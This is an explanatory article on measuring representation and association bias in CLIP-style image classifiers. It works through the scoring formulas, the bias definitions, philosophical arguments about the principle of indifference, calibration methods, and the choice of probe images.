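# Measuring representation bias and association bias in trained image classifiers

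## Group probabilities, label probabilities and the two kinds of bias

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and assigns a probability to each label on a list. Suppose the picture shows an empty parked car and the only labels are "man" and "woman". Neither label fits, but many classifiers still have to divide a total probability of one between them, and the division can be very uneven. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text, associated cars, ties and tools with men.

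One uneven answer about one car proves little, so the six Google DeepMind researchers defined two measures that average over many pictures. A model has *representation bias* if the average probability it gives a social group is above or below a chosen target. It has *association bias* if it gives a label such as "nurse" a different average probability on pictures of women than on pictures of men. Each measure also has a version for data sets, which lets researchers compare the skew in a model with the skew in the pictures and captions it learned from.

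Later papers from the same company adopted these measures. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports representation bias for a family of image and text encoders and describes it as a tendency to link a random object, such as a car, with a gender. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) reports both measures and calls them first-order and second-order statistics. A first-order statistic is an average of one quantity, here how often a group appears, and a second-order statistic describes how two quantities go together, here a group and a label. These models matter well beyond image labelling because developers build them into larger systems that handle both images and text. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) calls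 them foundational to such systems and tests 194 publicly available ones.

### How CLIP and SigLIP score captions

CLIP (contrastive language-image pretraining) refers to both a model that OpenAI released in 2021 and the method for training others like it. OpenAI trained the original on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet to predict which caption belonged to which image. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 models for their study.

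A CLIP model consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers (384 or 768 in the 2024 experiments). Training pushes the embeddings of a picture and its own caption together and the embeddings of mismatched pairs apart. The trained model can then score a picture against any labels a user writes. This is called zero-shot classification because the model was not specifically trained on those labels.

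The calculation is short. Write $z^v$ for the embedding of the picture and $z^t_k$ for the embedding of the $k$-th caption. The model takes the inner product of the two (multiply the lists entry by entry and add up), which gives a similarity $l_k = \langle z^v, z^t_k \rangle$. It divides each similarity by a positive number $T$, the temperature, whose value it learned in training. Then it applies the softmax function, which makes every score positive and scales the scores so that they sum to one:

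$$p_k = \frac{\exp(l_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(l_j/T)}$$

With only two captions the formula reduces to

$$p(\text{man}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(l_{\text{man}} - l_{\text{woman}})/T\right)}$$

and only the difference between the two similarities is left in it. Say the car has a similarity of 0.22 with "man" and 0.20 with "woman", and the temperature is 0.01. The difference divided by the temperature is 2, and the probability of "man" is 0.88. Now take a picture that fits both captions far worse, with similarities of 0.05 and 0.03. The probability of "man" is again 0.88. So a high probability for "man" is no sign that the model has detected a man, or anybody. It means that "man" fits better than "woman", perhaps by very little, with the temperature setting how far a small difference gets stretched.

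SigLIP, a successor to CLIP, works differently in training. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, dropped the softmax and turned every image-caption pair into a separate yes-or-no problem: do these two belong together? The score for a pair with embeddings $x$ and $y$, both scaled to length one, is

$$\sigma(t\, x \cdot y + b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

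where $t$ and $b$ are two more numbers that the model learns. Training starts with $t = 10$ and $b = -10$. A pair with no similarity at all then begins with a score of roughly 1 in 22,000, which suits a setting where nearly every possible pairing in a batch of tens of thousands is a mismatch.

These scores need not sum to one across captions. On the parked car, a SigLIP model can score both "man" and "woman" near zero, which is arguably the right response. In practice, this advantage tends to disappear during classification. *BiCLIP* (2026), a paper on adapting such models to new domains, explains that the usual procedure is to apply a softmax to the candidate labels' scores, even though the model was trained with a sigmoid. The offset $b$ is the same for every caption, so it cancels, leaving the CLIP formula with $t$ in place of $1/T$, and the probabilities of the two captions must again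 sum to one.

A second difficulty with SigLIP is that, as Alabdulmohsin and colleagues note, it does not provide calibrated probabilities. Scores are calibrated when they match real frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases scored 0.7 turn out to be true. A softmax does not calibrate the scores, since it only makes them sum to one. When Alabdulmohsin and colleagues measured association bias in their own SigLIP models, they had the model choose between two pictures instead of averaging probabilities.

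### Why the studies write "perceived" gender

A sensitive attribute is a social category such as gender, age group or skin tone, and its values are the groups. To measure bias between groups, a person or a program has to assign pictures to them, but neither can tell a person's gender for certain from a picture.

In *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness*, Schumann, Ricco and colleagues (2021) relabelled 100,000 of the about nine million pictures in Open Images. The 2024 study measured association bias on the resulting data set, MIAP, among others. Annotators drew a box around every person and labelled that person's perceived gender presentation "predominantly feminine", "predominantly masculine" or "unknown". The team told them to consider the whole appearance, since someone may present as masculine while wearing jewelry. The team left out a "non-binary" option, reasoning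 that nobody can label gender identity from an image and only the person can report it. *VisoGender* (2023), a data set for testing how models match pronouns to people in pictures, uses the same terms and includes a warning that annotators' own biases affect their choices.

Annotators marked 174,047 of MIAP's 454,331 boxes as masculine, 100,672 as feminine and 179,612, or 40%, as unknown. The unknown share is higher in the released version because the team also set the gender label to "unknown" for everyone whom annotators had marked as young. The groups "perceived men" and "perceived women" therefore exclude a large share of the boxes.

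A billion training pairs are too many to annotate by hand, so Alabdulmohsin and colleagues ran an image classifier over the pictures and searched the captions for gendered words and occupations. Each method finds things that the other misses. The caption "female judge sentencing" gave both the occupation and the gender, while the gender of an archer whose caption mentioned only a bow and arrow came from the image classifier. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also searched the captions because classifiers make the kind of mistake under study. The researchers recall a case from earlier work in which a photograph of a female astronaut could pass for a "housewife in an orange jumpsuit". Annotating by machine is cheaper than the method of Schumann and colleagues, who avoided machine-made labels for fear of importing a classifier's bias into a fairness data set. That concern applies here too, because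 a biased annotator will make the data look more or less skewed than they are.

### From fairness criteria to the four definitions

Machine learning already had statistical definitions of fairness. Demographic parity requires a classifier to make a given prediction at the same rate in every group. Equalized odds requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group. Researchers developed both around systems with a fixed output, such as a decision to grant or refuse a loan.

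Alabdulmohsin and colleagues argue that these criteria do not extend easily to a model with an open vocabulary, meaning one whose set of possible inputs and outputs has no bound. Users can always type in a new label, so an auditor has no complete list of predictions whose rates can be compared. They add that the criteria might give contradictory results under different set-ups. They cite *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2022), which set out to show how different experimental settings can drastically shift conclusions about bias. That study concerns text generators, so it supports a claim about image models only indirectly. Equalized odds has a more basic problem because it compares rates of true and false positives. These exist only where there is a correct answer, and the question "man or woman?" has none for the parked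 car.

The measurement uses a short, fixed list of captions and compares averages. Each example in a data set has a list $s$ of $m$ zeros and ones, with one entry per group. The first entry might record whether the example shows a perceived woman, the second whether it shows a perceived man, and the next ten which step of the Monk scale of skin tones applies. A second list $y$ does the same for $c$ labels, such as occupations. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the examples, and $\pi_k$ for the target share of group $k$.

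**Data representation bias** is the largest gap between a group's target share and its actual share:

$$\max_k \left| \pi_k - \mathbb{E}[s_k] \right|$$

If the target is 50% men and 50% women, and men make up 80% of the data, the bias is 0.30. It would also be 0.30 with 80% women, because the absolute value removes the direction of the gap. The definition does not fix $\pi$, since the desirable shares may vary with the context. Because the measure uses absolute gaps, it is almost insensitive to small groups. If the target for an age group is 1% and the data contain nobody of that age, the group adds a gap of only 0.01, which is small compared with the gap from even a modest imbalance between men and women.

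**Data association bias** is the largest difference in how often a label occurs inside and outside a group:

$$\max_{k,r} \left| \mathbb{E}[y_r \mid s_k = 1] - \mathbb{E}[y_r \mid s_k = 0] \right|$$

The vertical bar inside each average means "among the examples where". Suppose that every picture shows either one man or one woman, and that a label applies to 20% of the women's pictures and 8% of the men's. The association bias for that label is then 0.12. This formula has no target, and its score can vary independently of representation bias. For example, association bias can be present in a data set with equal numbers of men and women and absent from one with 80% men. The measure is presented as an extension of demographic parity.

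The formula compares pictures of women with all other pictures, not just pictures of men, because $s_k = 0$ covers everything outside the group. In a web data set, that includes landscapes and furniture. For example, a data set could keep the 20% label rate for women and the 8% rate for men, but have women alone in 12% of its pictures, men alone in another 12%, and nobody in the remaining 76%, where the label never occurs. The rate among pictures without a woman would then be about 1%, and the bias would rise from 0.12 to 0.19, although the pictures of women and men have not changed.

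The method of annotation can matter even more. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues construct a toy data set of eight examples with separate image-based and text-based annotations. If an attribute counts as present whenever either source detects it, the label occurs in half of the group's examples and half of the others, so the association bias is zero. The image annotations alone give rates of 50% in the group and 0% outside it, a bias of 0.5, while the text annotations alone give 0% and 60%, a bias of 0.6. These biases run in opposite directions and cancel when the annotations are merged, but the image and text networks would each still train on skewed data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore keep the two sets of annotations as separate entries and remove the correlations between all combinations of them, which gives a stronger guarantee against bias than merging them first.

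The model versions put predicted probabilities where the data versions have annotations. **Model representation bias** is

$$\max_k \left| \pi_k - \mathbb{E}[f_k(x)] \right|$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to group $k$ on input $x$. **Model association bias** is

$$\max_{k,r} \left| \mathbb{E}[f_r(x) \mid s_k = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f_r(x) \mid s_k = 0] \right|$$

where $f_r(x)$ is the probability of label $r$. The letter $f$ does double duty here. In the first formula the captions name groups ("man", "woman") and in the second they name labels ("nurse", "pilot"), though the same CLIP model can produce both sets of probabilities.

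The two model measures need different pictures. Association bias needs pictures of people, annotated with each person's perceived group, so any uncertainty about perceived gender affects the measure. Representation bias needs no annotations. It can even be computed on pictures of cars, provided there is a reason to expect a particular average. For this the paper uses the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities when no evidence favours either side. Because the formula averages before it compares, a lean towards "man" on cars and an equal lean towards "woman" on handbags cancel out.

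Fixing a list of captions makes an open vocabulary manageable, but both kinds of bias score still depend on the list as well as the model. When association bias is measured on data, adding an occupation to the list can raise the score or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it, because the score is a maximum over the list. In a model with a softmax over the whole list, a new caption lowers the probability of every other caption, so all the differences may change.

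### Groups that overlap and probabilities that cannot

The data and model versions of representation bias use the same symbol $\pi$, which makes a tension between the definitions easy to miss. In the data, groups may overlap, so the target shares need not sum to one. One picture can show a man and a woman, each of whom also has an age and a skin tone. Targets of 50% for each of two genders and 10% for each of ten skin tones sum to two. The sum can also be less than one, because many web pictures show nobody. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, for example, set the target at 12% for each perceived gender when they demonstrated their method for balancing a data set.

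A model's group probabilities have no such freedom. The definition requires $f$ to output a probability distribution, and the softmax delivers one, so the averages $\mathbb{E}[f_k(x)]$ always sum to one. Take the target $\pi = (0.12, 0.12)$ and a model with two captions. If its average probability for "man" is $a$, its average for "woman" is $1-a$, and the two gaps are $|0.12 - a|$ and $|a - 0.88|$. The larger gap is smallest at $a = 0.5$, where both equal 0.38. No model can score lower, however evenly it treats men and women. In general, the gaps over $m$ groups must add up to at least the distance between the sum of the targets and one, so the largest is at least

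$$\frac{\left| 1 - \sum_k \pi_k \right|}{m}$$

For the twelve groups of gender and skin tone above, this floor is 1/12, or about 0.08.

The 2024 results do not have this problem. The evaluation used two captions, "man" and "woman", and tracked the average difference between their probabilities, which is zero at an even split. The 12% target was used only to balance data. The problem arises if someone takes the group shares of a web data set as the target and then scores a two-caption model against them. A data set with 12% men and 12% women would score a perfect zero, but the model could do no better than 0.38 because its two probabilities must sum to 1. This difference would look like bias amplification, where a model has a stronger skew than its data, even if the model had no skew.

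Rescaling the target to cover only the two groups, here to (0.5, 0.5), removes the floor. With several attributes, each needs its own list of captions and its own softmax, so that the probabilities for gender, for example, are normalized separately from those for skin tone. Adding a third caption for pictures without people, with a target of 0.76, would also make the sums agree, as long as few pictures show a man and a woman together. The raw sigmoid scores of a SigLIP model need not sum to one, so they could in principle match overlapping shares directly, but without calibration their averages have no clear meaning as shares.

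## Choosing the target: what the principle of indifference asks

The choice of target can reverse the result of a test for representation bias. Suppose a model gives "man" an average probability of 0.6 over a set of pictures. The model is biased towards men by 0.1 relative to an even split, but towards women by 0.2 relative to a target of 80% men.

In one sentence, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues defend the even split they use in their test of CLIP by saying that models should follow the principle of indifference if images contain no relevant evidence about the groups.

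The idea behind the principle goes back to de Moivre and Laplace, who calculated probabilities by counting equally possible cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) credits the name to John Maynard Keynes, who was "no friend of the principle". Eva's *Principles of Indifference* (2019), which Alabdulmohsin and colleagues cite, gives a standard statement of it. When exactly one of $n$ alternatives is true and a rational agent has no relevant evidence about which, the agent gives each a probability of $1/n$.

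Written out in full, the argument for an even target is:

1. A picture such as the empty parked car carries no relevant evidence about the $m$ groups.
2. Without relevant evidence, each of the $m$ groups is due a probability of $1/m$.
3. The model should therefore output $f_k(x) = 1/m$ for every group on every such picture.
4. The average of these outputs is also $1/m$, so the target is $\pi_k = 1/m$.

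The argument leaves out two conditions. The principle requires exactly one alternative to be true, and neither "man" nor "woman" is true of an empty car. The principle also applies to degrees of belief, whereas a softmax output only compares captions. Applying it to a classifier is therefore an analogy, in which the model should score captions the way a rational agent without evidence would assign degrees of belief. Whether real pictures are ever free of evidence is a separate problem that depends on how the auditor chooses them.

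### Even on average, uneven on every picture

The principle applies to each picture separately, but representation bias is computed from averages over many pictures. Suppose a model assigns probability 1 to "man" on half of the pictures and probability 1 to "woman" on the rest. Both averages are 0.5, so its representation bias is zero, the best possible score, even though it violates the principle on every picture.

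A stricter measure takes the size of the gap on each picture before averaging over all $N$ pictures:

$$\max_k \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left| f_k(x_i) - \frac{1}{m} \right|$$

The model above scores 0.5, the worst possible result with two groups. A model that gives "man" 0.88 on cars and 0.12 on an equal number of handbags scores 0.38, although its representation bias is also zero. With an even target, the per-picture score cannot be lower than the representation bias, because gaps in opposite directions cancel only when the predictions are averaged before they are compared with the target. A per-picture score of zero therefore guarantees a representation bias of zero, but the reverse does not hold.

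Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) had already trained a model with a per-picture penalty of this kind in *Women also Snowboard*. They wanted to stop photo-captioning programs from guessing a person's gender from the surroundings, such as a kitchen or a snowboard. They covered the people in training pictures with a patch of the picture's average pixel value. Wherever the human caption had "man" or "woman", they penalised the model by the absolute difference between the probabilities of those two words. Their reasoning, close to that of the 2024 study, was that the two words should be equally probable in an image devoid of gender information. But their model had a whole vocabulary, so it could also avoid the penalty by giving both words a low probability and writing "person", which a CLIP model with only two captions cannot do.

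The per-picture measure also has a drawback. CLIP's temperature can turn a tiny difference in similarity into a large gap in probability, and many pictures will produce such a difference, some just by chance. A model with no general lean towards men or women can therefore still get a high per-picture score. The average is better at detecting a lean that goes the same way on most pictures, so it makes sense to report both.

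### How the list of options changes the answer

With the captions "man" and "woman", an even split gives "man" 1/2. If "girl" is added, "man" gets 1/3, although the picture is the same. Eva takes a similar example from Keynes. Suppose a stranger comes from France, Great Britain or Ireland, and we have no evidence about which. France gets 1/3 if each country is a separate option, but 1/2 if the options are "France" and "Great Britain or Ireland".

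Once the caption "no person" is added, the principle no longer applies to the list as a whole, because an empty car is excellent evidence for that caption. A good model should give "no person" a probability close to 1 and divide the small remainder between "man" and "woman". A softmax keeps the ratio between the probabilities of any two captions the same whatever else is on the list, so a model that gives "man" 0.88 and "woman" 0.12 with two captions might give them 0.0088 and 0.0012 with three. The gap between them falls from 0.76 to less than 0.01, but the ratio in favor of "man" is unchanged.

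Two classic paradoxes show that the problem is not limited to captions. Eva uses Bas van Fraassen's example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of at most 2 feet, where we have no other evidence about their size. If the options are a side of 0 to 1 foot and a side of 1 to 2 feet, each gets a probability of 1/2. But each face has an area of at most 4 square feet, and if the options are the four one-square-foot ranges, each gets 1/4. A cube with sides of up to 1 foot is the same as a cube with faces of up to 1 square foot, so the same proposition gets a probability of both 1/2 and 1/4.

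The other paradox is from Joseph Bertrand, who published it in 1889. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its corners touch the circle, then draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. How probable is it that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle? There are at least three answers:

- If every pair of endpoints is equally probable, the answer is 1/3. Put a corner of the triangle at one end of the chord, and the other end must fall on the third of the circle between the other two corners.
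- If every distance from the centre is equally probable, the answer is 1/2, because the chord must pass within half a radius of the centre.
- If every midpoint inside the circle is equally probable, the answer is 1/4, because the midpoint must lie in a smaller circle with half the radius and hence a quarter of the area.

One reply, which Eva attributes to Keynes among others, is that some ways of dividing the options are privileged. In the cube factory, for example, one could apply the principle only to the four area ranges and derive the probabilities for length from those. The choice is hard to justify. Williamson (2018), in *Justifying the principle of indifference*, avoids the infinite cases by assuming a finite set of basic possibilities, the finest distinctions that an agent can express. A fixed list of captions could serve as this set for a classifier, but the auditor wrote the list.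 The model accepts any caption, so it has no finest set of its own.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes instead used symmetry, arguing that two problems involving the same information should get the same probabilities. This helps with gender. Swapping the male and female words leaves the lists {man, woman} and {man, woman, boy, girl} unchanged, so the male options together get half the probability in each. But the swap turns {man, woman, girl} into {woman, man, boy}, so symmetry gives no reason for equal male and female shares there. It does not help with age groups either, because no comparable swap shows whether the boundary between "young" and "old" should be at 30 or 50.

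Appeals to symmetry have not settled whether the general principle holds. Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, finds that Jaynes's solution and a later one by Louis Marinoff both fail, and concludes that the paradox still refutes the general principle. An auditor with two captions needs a much weaker principle, but the evidence must be symmetrical as well as the words. Gallow (2023), in *Indifference to anti humean chances*, describes such a principle, which Keynes and Roger White have held. It assigns equal credence to propositions for which the evidence is symmetrical, without treating a lack of evidence as symmetry.

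### Are base rates evidence?

Suppose that 80% of the people in a collection of pictures are men. A forecaster who has to predict the gender of the next person without seeing the picture should give a probability of 0.8 that the person is a man. Statisticians often score a forecast by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome, so a lower score is better. Answering 0.8 every time averages 0.50, while answering 0.5 averages 0.69.

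Williamson defends the principle of indifference but would agree with the forecaster. In Williamson's account, an agent must first match its beliefs to any known chances, and then use indifference only to choose among the answers that the evidence leaves open. If the agent knows that the share of men is 80%, the answer is 0.8. If it knows only that the share is between 60% and 90%, the answer is 0.6, the value in that range closest to an even split. The answer is 0.5 only if the range includes 50%.

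According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that cases without any evidence arise outside artificial examples. People know a good deal about coins before they toss one, for example. Treating the evidence as balanced instead of absent makes the argument almost circular, because the most obvious definition of balanced evidence is that it makes every alternative equally probable, which is what the principle was meant to establish.

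Some neural networks behave rather like the forecaster. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, gave trained networks inputs increasingly unlike their training data, such as noisy pictures, or sketches in place of photographs. Across eight data sets, the predictions tended to approach a constant, close to the best answer a network could give without seeing the input. For an ordinary classifier, that constant is the share of each label in the training data. This happens partly because unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals inside the network, so its output depends mostly on constants learned in training. Exceptions included adversarial inputs, which are altered to mislead a network. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that this kind of failure can be harder to notice than a wildly wrong output, because a plausible constant arouses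 less suspicion.

If CLIP did the same, an average of 0.8 for "man" on empty cars might just reproduce the base rate. The comparison is loose, though, because a parked car is a familiar picture for a model trained on the web, even if "man" and "woman" are odd captions for it, and because CLIP learned from free text rather than a fixed set of labels with known shares.

The case for 0.5 starts from the possibility that the base rate will change. If the next collection contains only women, answering 0.8 for "man" gives a loss of 1.61 per picture, while answering 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 whatever the collection contains. Williamson proves more generally that when the evidence allows an even split, that answer minimises the worst-case expected loss. The proof assumes that the same loss function applies to every alternative. If an error about a woman carried twice the loss of the same error about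 a man, the safest probability for "man" would be about 0.38.

*Women also Snowboard* shows how a changed base rate can affect a model's error rate. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary captioning model on pictures with about three men for every woman. It confused men and women in 12.8% of test pictures with a similar ratio, and in 19.3% when the test set had equal numbers. If the error rate for each gender was the same in both sets, it was roughly 6% for men and 32% for women. So a lean toward the larger group can seem fairly harmless on average but cause many errors for the smaller group.

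All of this assumes that there is a person in the picture. If the picture shows an empty car, neither 0.8 nor 0.5 describes anyone, so one could argue that the question has no answer. We could instead ask a question that has one, such as whether the car's owner is a man, or whether a web page showing the car is more likely to mention a man. But ownership records and captions would then be relevant evidence, and they may well support a probability other than 0.5.

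Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, notes that the probabilities for dice are unambiguous because people make dice perfect cubes and roll them vigorously. Nothing comparable fixes the probabilities for the parked car. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects that adopting an indifference principle normally means confusing risk, where there are definite odds, with uncertainty, where there may be none. Weatherson is attacking a principle for agents who do not know which of several people they are, but the objection applies at least as well to a picture with no people in it.

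The better defence of 0.5 here is practical. Williamson generally prefers practical arguments for indifference, because the principle goes well beyond the evidence, while considerations of accuracy should at most require beliefs to fit the evidence. For a picture of an empty car, 0.5 is no more accurate than 0.8. The reason to prefer it is fairness, since it does not favour men in applications that the developer cannot foresee.

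### Eva's version and why a softmax cannot satisfy it

Eva states the equal-probability principle mainly to show what is wrong with it. The article's own proposal replaces numerical probabilities with comparisons, in which an agent is either more confident in one proposition than another or equally confident in both. Eva also drops the common assumption that an agent must make one of these judgements about every pair of propositions, so an agent can leave some pairs uncompared.

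The obvious way to translate indifference into these terms, requiring equal confidence in every alternative, avoids contradictions but leads to bad decisions about the cube factory. The two ranges of length are equally plausible, as are the four ranges of area, and one range of length is the same as one range of area, so the agent must be equally confident in all six. The agent must then be as confident that the area is between 1 and 2 square feet as that it is between 1 and 4. Suppose the agent has a ticket that pays a million dollars if the area is between 1 and 2 square feet. The agent would not pay a cent to exchange it for a ticket that pays the same amount if the area is anywhere between 1 and 4.

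Eva therefore defends a different principle, that an agent without relevant evidence should make no comparison between the alternatives. Equal confidence carries over from one pair to the next, which caused the trouble above. The absence of a comparison does not carry over, so the agent can still be more confident in the wider range of areas than in the narrower one. Eva proves that, given one mild extra condition, an agent without any evidence about contingent matters should rank one proposition above another only where logic requires it, as it does for the wider range.

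An older proposal represents suspended judgement by the whole interval of probabilities from 0 to 1. Eva rejects this because, as Susanna Rinard has shown, an agent who starts with that interval may never learn anything. Suppose an urn contains either only green marbles or one green marble in ten. Drawing a green marble should favour the all-green urn, but the agent's interval stays at 0 to 1. In Eva's system, the agent can start without ranking the two kinds of urn and still rank the all-green one higher after the draw.

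A softmax cannot satisfy Eva's principle if its outputs count as degrees of confidence. It always assigns numbers to "man" and "woman", so its outputs always imply either more confidence in one or equal confidence in both. Even 0.5 for each is a judgement of equal confidence, which Eva's principle rules out when there is no evidence. The citation in the 2024 study therefore supports the wording of the equal-probability principle, but Eva's argument goes against using that principle to justify an even target.

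A system that combines several models could come closer. Eva illustrates missing comparisons with sets of probability functions. If some functions in a set rank "man" higher and others rank "woman" higher, the set as a whole makes no comparison. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained three copies of each model from different random starting points, and an auditor could treat such copies as a set of this kind. If the copies ranked the two captions differently for the car, the system would return no answer. Three copies that all returned exactly 0.5 would not count as a missing comparison, since they would all assign the two captions equal probability.

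Developers can also train a model to abstain. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues set a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With these rewards, always answering "man" in a population with 80% men gives an average reward of $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 4 = 0$, the same as always abstaining. Abstaining might be a more sensible response to an empty car than an even split, but the two-caption test does not include that option.

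### When to use another target

The 2024 study justifies leaving π open by citing Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*. They write that any "desired distribution" of age, gender or ethnicity depends on where people develop or use a model, since ethnic make-up, for example, varies between countries and regions. They also accept some associations between groups and captions as legitimate. Accurate search results for "19th century dockworker", for instance, should show mostly men. For other phrases, such as "a good person", they assume that the results should not depend on demographic group, though they call this a simplification.

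The most common alternative to an even split is a population share, which makes sense when pictures show people and the user wants the results to resemble a particular population, as in a search for passengers on a train. The choice between the two usually makes little difference for gender, because men and women each make up about half of most populations, but it can matter a great deal for age or skin tone. An even target over the ten steps of the Monk scale gives each step 10%, whatever the population looks like, and merging steps changes the targets. Population shares avoid this problem because the share of a merged group is the sum of the shares of the groups in it.

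Choosing the population is harder. It could be the residents of a country, the users of a product or the people who appear in photographs on the web, and the shares of each group may differ greatly among these populations. Past habits of photography have shaped the last one most directly, so using it as the target could count an existing skew as correct. Pictures of empty cars have no obvious reference population.

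Even a uniform target may depend on the images for its justification. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) uses a score called MaxSkew for image search. It takes the share $r_{a,k}$ of each group $a$ among the first $k$ results and compares it with an even share over the set of groups $\mathcal{A}$:

$$\max_{a} \log \frac{r_{a,k}}{1/|\mathcal{A}|}$$

The test uses queries such as "a photo of a smart person" on FairFace, a set of face images balanced across demographic groups. A search that ignored gender would return about half men and half women from this set, and score near zero. In a collection with 80% men, the same search would return about 80% men and score $\log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47$. An even target can still be appropriate there, since a user may want equal numbers from an unequal collection, but the score would combine the collection's skew with the model's.

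Targets that depend on context fit the intended use best, but they make results harder to compare between studies. They also let the auditor give any classifier a representation bias of zero by setting π to the classifier's own averages. The auditor should therefore fix the target, and give the reason for it, before running the model. For the captions "man" and "woman" on pictures without people, an even split is reasonable on grounds of fairness. For pictures of people, the average probability should match each group's actual share of the test set if the aim is calibration in the mean.

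### Content-free prompts in language models

Three years before the CLIP study, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) used a similar test in *Calibrate Before Use* to make language models more accurate. They gave GPT-3 a prompt with a few labelled examples and asked it to label a new text as positive or negative. To find out whether the prompt favoured one label, they replaced the new text with "N/A". Ideally, they write, the model would answer 50% positive and 50% negative. With one pair of examples, it answered 61.8% positive.

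They corrected this by dividing each label's probability by its probability for the empty input. If the model gives a real text a 60% probability of being positive and 40% of being negative, dividing by 0.618 and 0.382 gives 0.97 and 1.05, so the answer changes to negative. In their experiments they averaged the probabilities from three such inputs: "N/A", an empty string and a marker for a masked word. The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

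Part of the bias came from the labels. On a test with equal numbers of texts in 14 categories, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", and it tended to favor labels that were common words. Something similar could affect a CLIP model, because its score for how well a picture of a car matches the word "man" depends on how it represents the word as well as on the picture.

Zhao and colleagues could check their correction against texts with known labels. If an even answer to "N/A" had made the other answers worse, accuracy would have fallen. The man-or-woman test on an empty car has no correct labels, so it cannot check the even target this way.

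Later work found that an input that looks empty can still carry information. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, describe a task of judging whether a sentence answers a question. When both the question and the sentence were replaced with "N/A", the model was biased towards yes, probably because the two strings were identical. Random words, which another team had proposed, also failed on this task. *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models* (2024) also uses meaningless inputs but selects them more carefully. The researchers generated many candidates and preferred those that the answer format could most naturally follow. With no labelled examples in the prompt, their method raised the average score across tasks from 44.3 to 54.0, while correcting only the outputs raised it to 51.1.

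Zhou and colleagues used a batch of real inputs instead of empty ones. Their method averages the model's score for each label across the batch and subtracts that average from the label's score on each input. They tested it on CLIP and on language models, and it needs no labelled data. But it has its own base-rate problem, because the average includes any real imbalance in the batch. If 80% of the portraits in a batch showed men, the subtraction would remove part of a correct lean towards "man" as if it were bias.

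## Choosing the images

Measuring representation bias requires probe images, which should contain no evidence about the groups. Measuring association bias requires labelled images of people. A poor choice of images for either measurement can make the model appear biased when it isn't, or hide a bias it has.

### People in the ImageNet probe set

To test for representation bias, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues took a random subset of 8,000 images from ImageNet, a collection that researchers have long used to train and test image classifiers. They used its best-known part, the 1,000 categories of a 2012 recognition contest. Most of the categories are animals and objects, and only three are people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

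But people also appear in the other categories, walking dogs or sitting on chairs. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) ran Amazon's face detector over 1,431,093 pictures and paid crowd workers to correct the results. They found at least one face in 243,198 pictures, or 17%, so a random sample of 8,000 would include about 1,360 such pictures. The share is 59% for clothing, 48% for musical instruments and 35% for wheeled vehicles, but less than 2% for birds and for insects. The true share of pictures with people must be higher than 17%, because a face count misses people facing away from the camera.

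Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that 20% of the probe images show one person each, and that 70% of these people are men. A model recognises all of them perfectly and gives "man" exactly 0.5 on every other picture. Its average for "man" is $0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.54$, so its representation bias against an even target is 0.04, although it did what we wanted on every picture. In general, if a share $q$ of the pictures show people and a share $m$ of those people are men, such a model scores

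$$q \left| m - \tfrac{1}{2} \right|$$

The same effect can hide a bias. If the model gave "man" only 0.45 on the pictures without people, its average would be $0.14 + 0.36 = 0.50$, and it would get a perfect score even though it consistently favoured "woman" on those pictures.

To use the formula, we need the share of men among the people in ImageNet, and estimates differ. Dulhanty and Wong (2019), in *Auditing ImageNet*, used a program to guess the gender of each detected face and labelled 58% as male. *Large image datasets* (2020) used different software, which found 73,746 men and 26,840 women, or 73% men. That software was also more conservative in detecting faces and found them in only about 6% of the pictures. Both audits imply nearly the same score for the ideal model, since 17% with 58% and 6% with 73% each give about 0.014. Combining the higher figure from each pair, 17% and 73%,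 gives 0.04.

The share of men is the less reliable of the two inputs. On a test set with known labels, Dulhanty and Wong's program was right about 94% of the men and 88% of the women, so it mislabeled women as men more often than the reverse. If it made errors at the same rates on ImageNet, the true share of men was about 56%. On portraits of members of parliament, its accuracy for women with darker skin was only 69%. *Large image datasets* compares two programs category by category. Their counts of people in each category had a correlation of 0.97, but their measures of gender skew had a correlation of only 0.72.

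### Screening out people

The remedy is to report the score both with and without the pictures that show people. The score with them allows comparison with earlier studies, but the argument from indifference covers only the score without them. The difference between the two scores shows how much those pictures contributed.

Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021) describe a screening method in *PASS*. To make a version of ImageNet without people, they first removed every picture in which Yang and colleagues had found a face, then ran a detector for human bodies and body parts over the rest. They published the list of remaining pictures, which an auditor can use, but they did not check it by hand because they only needed it for a side experiment.

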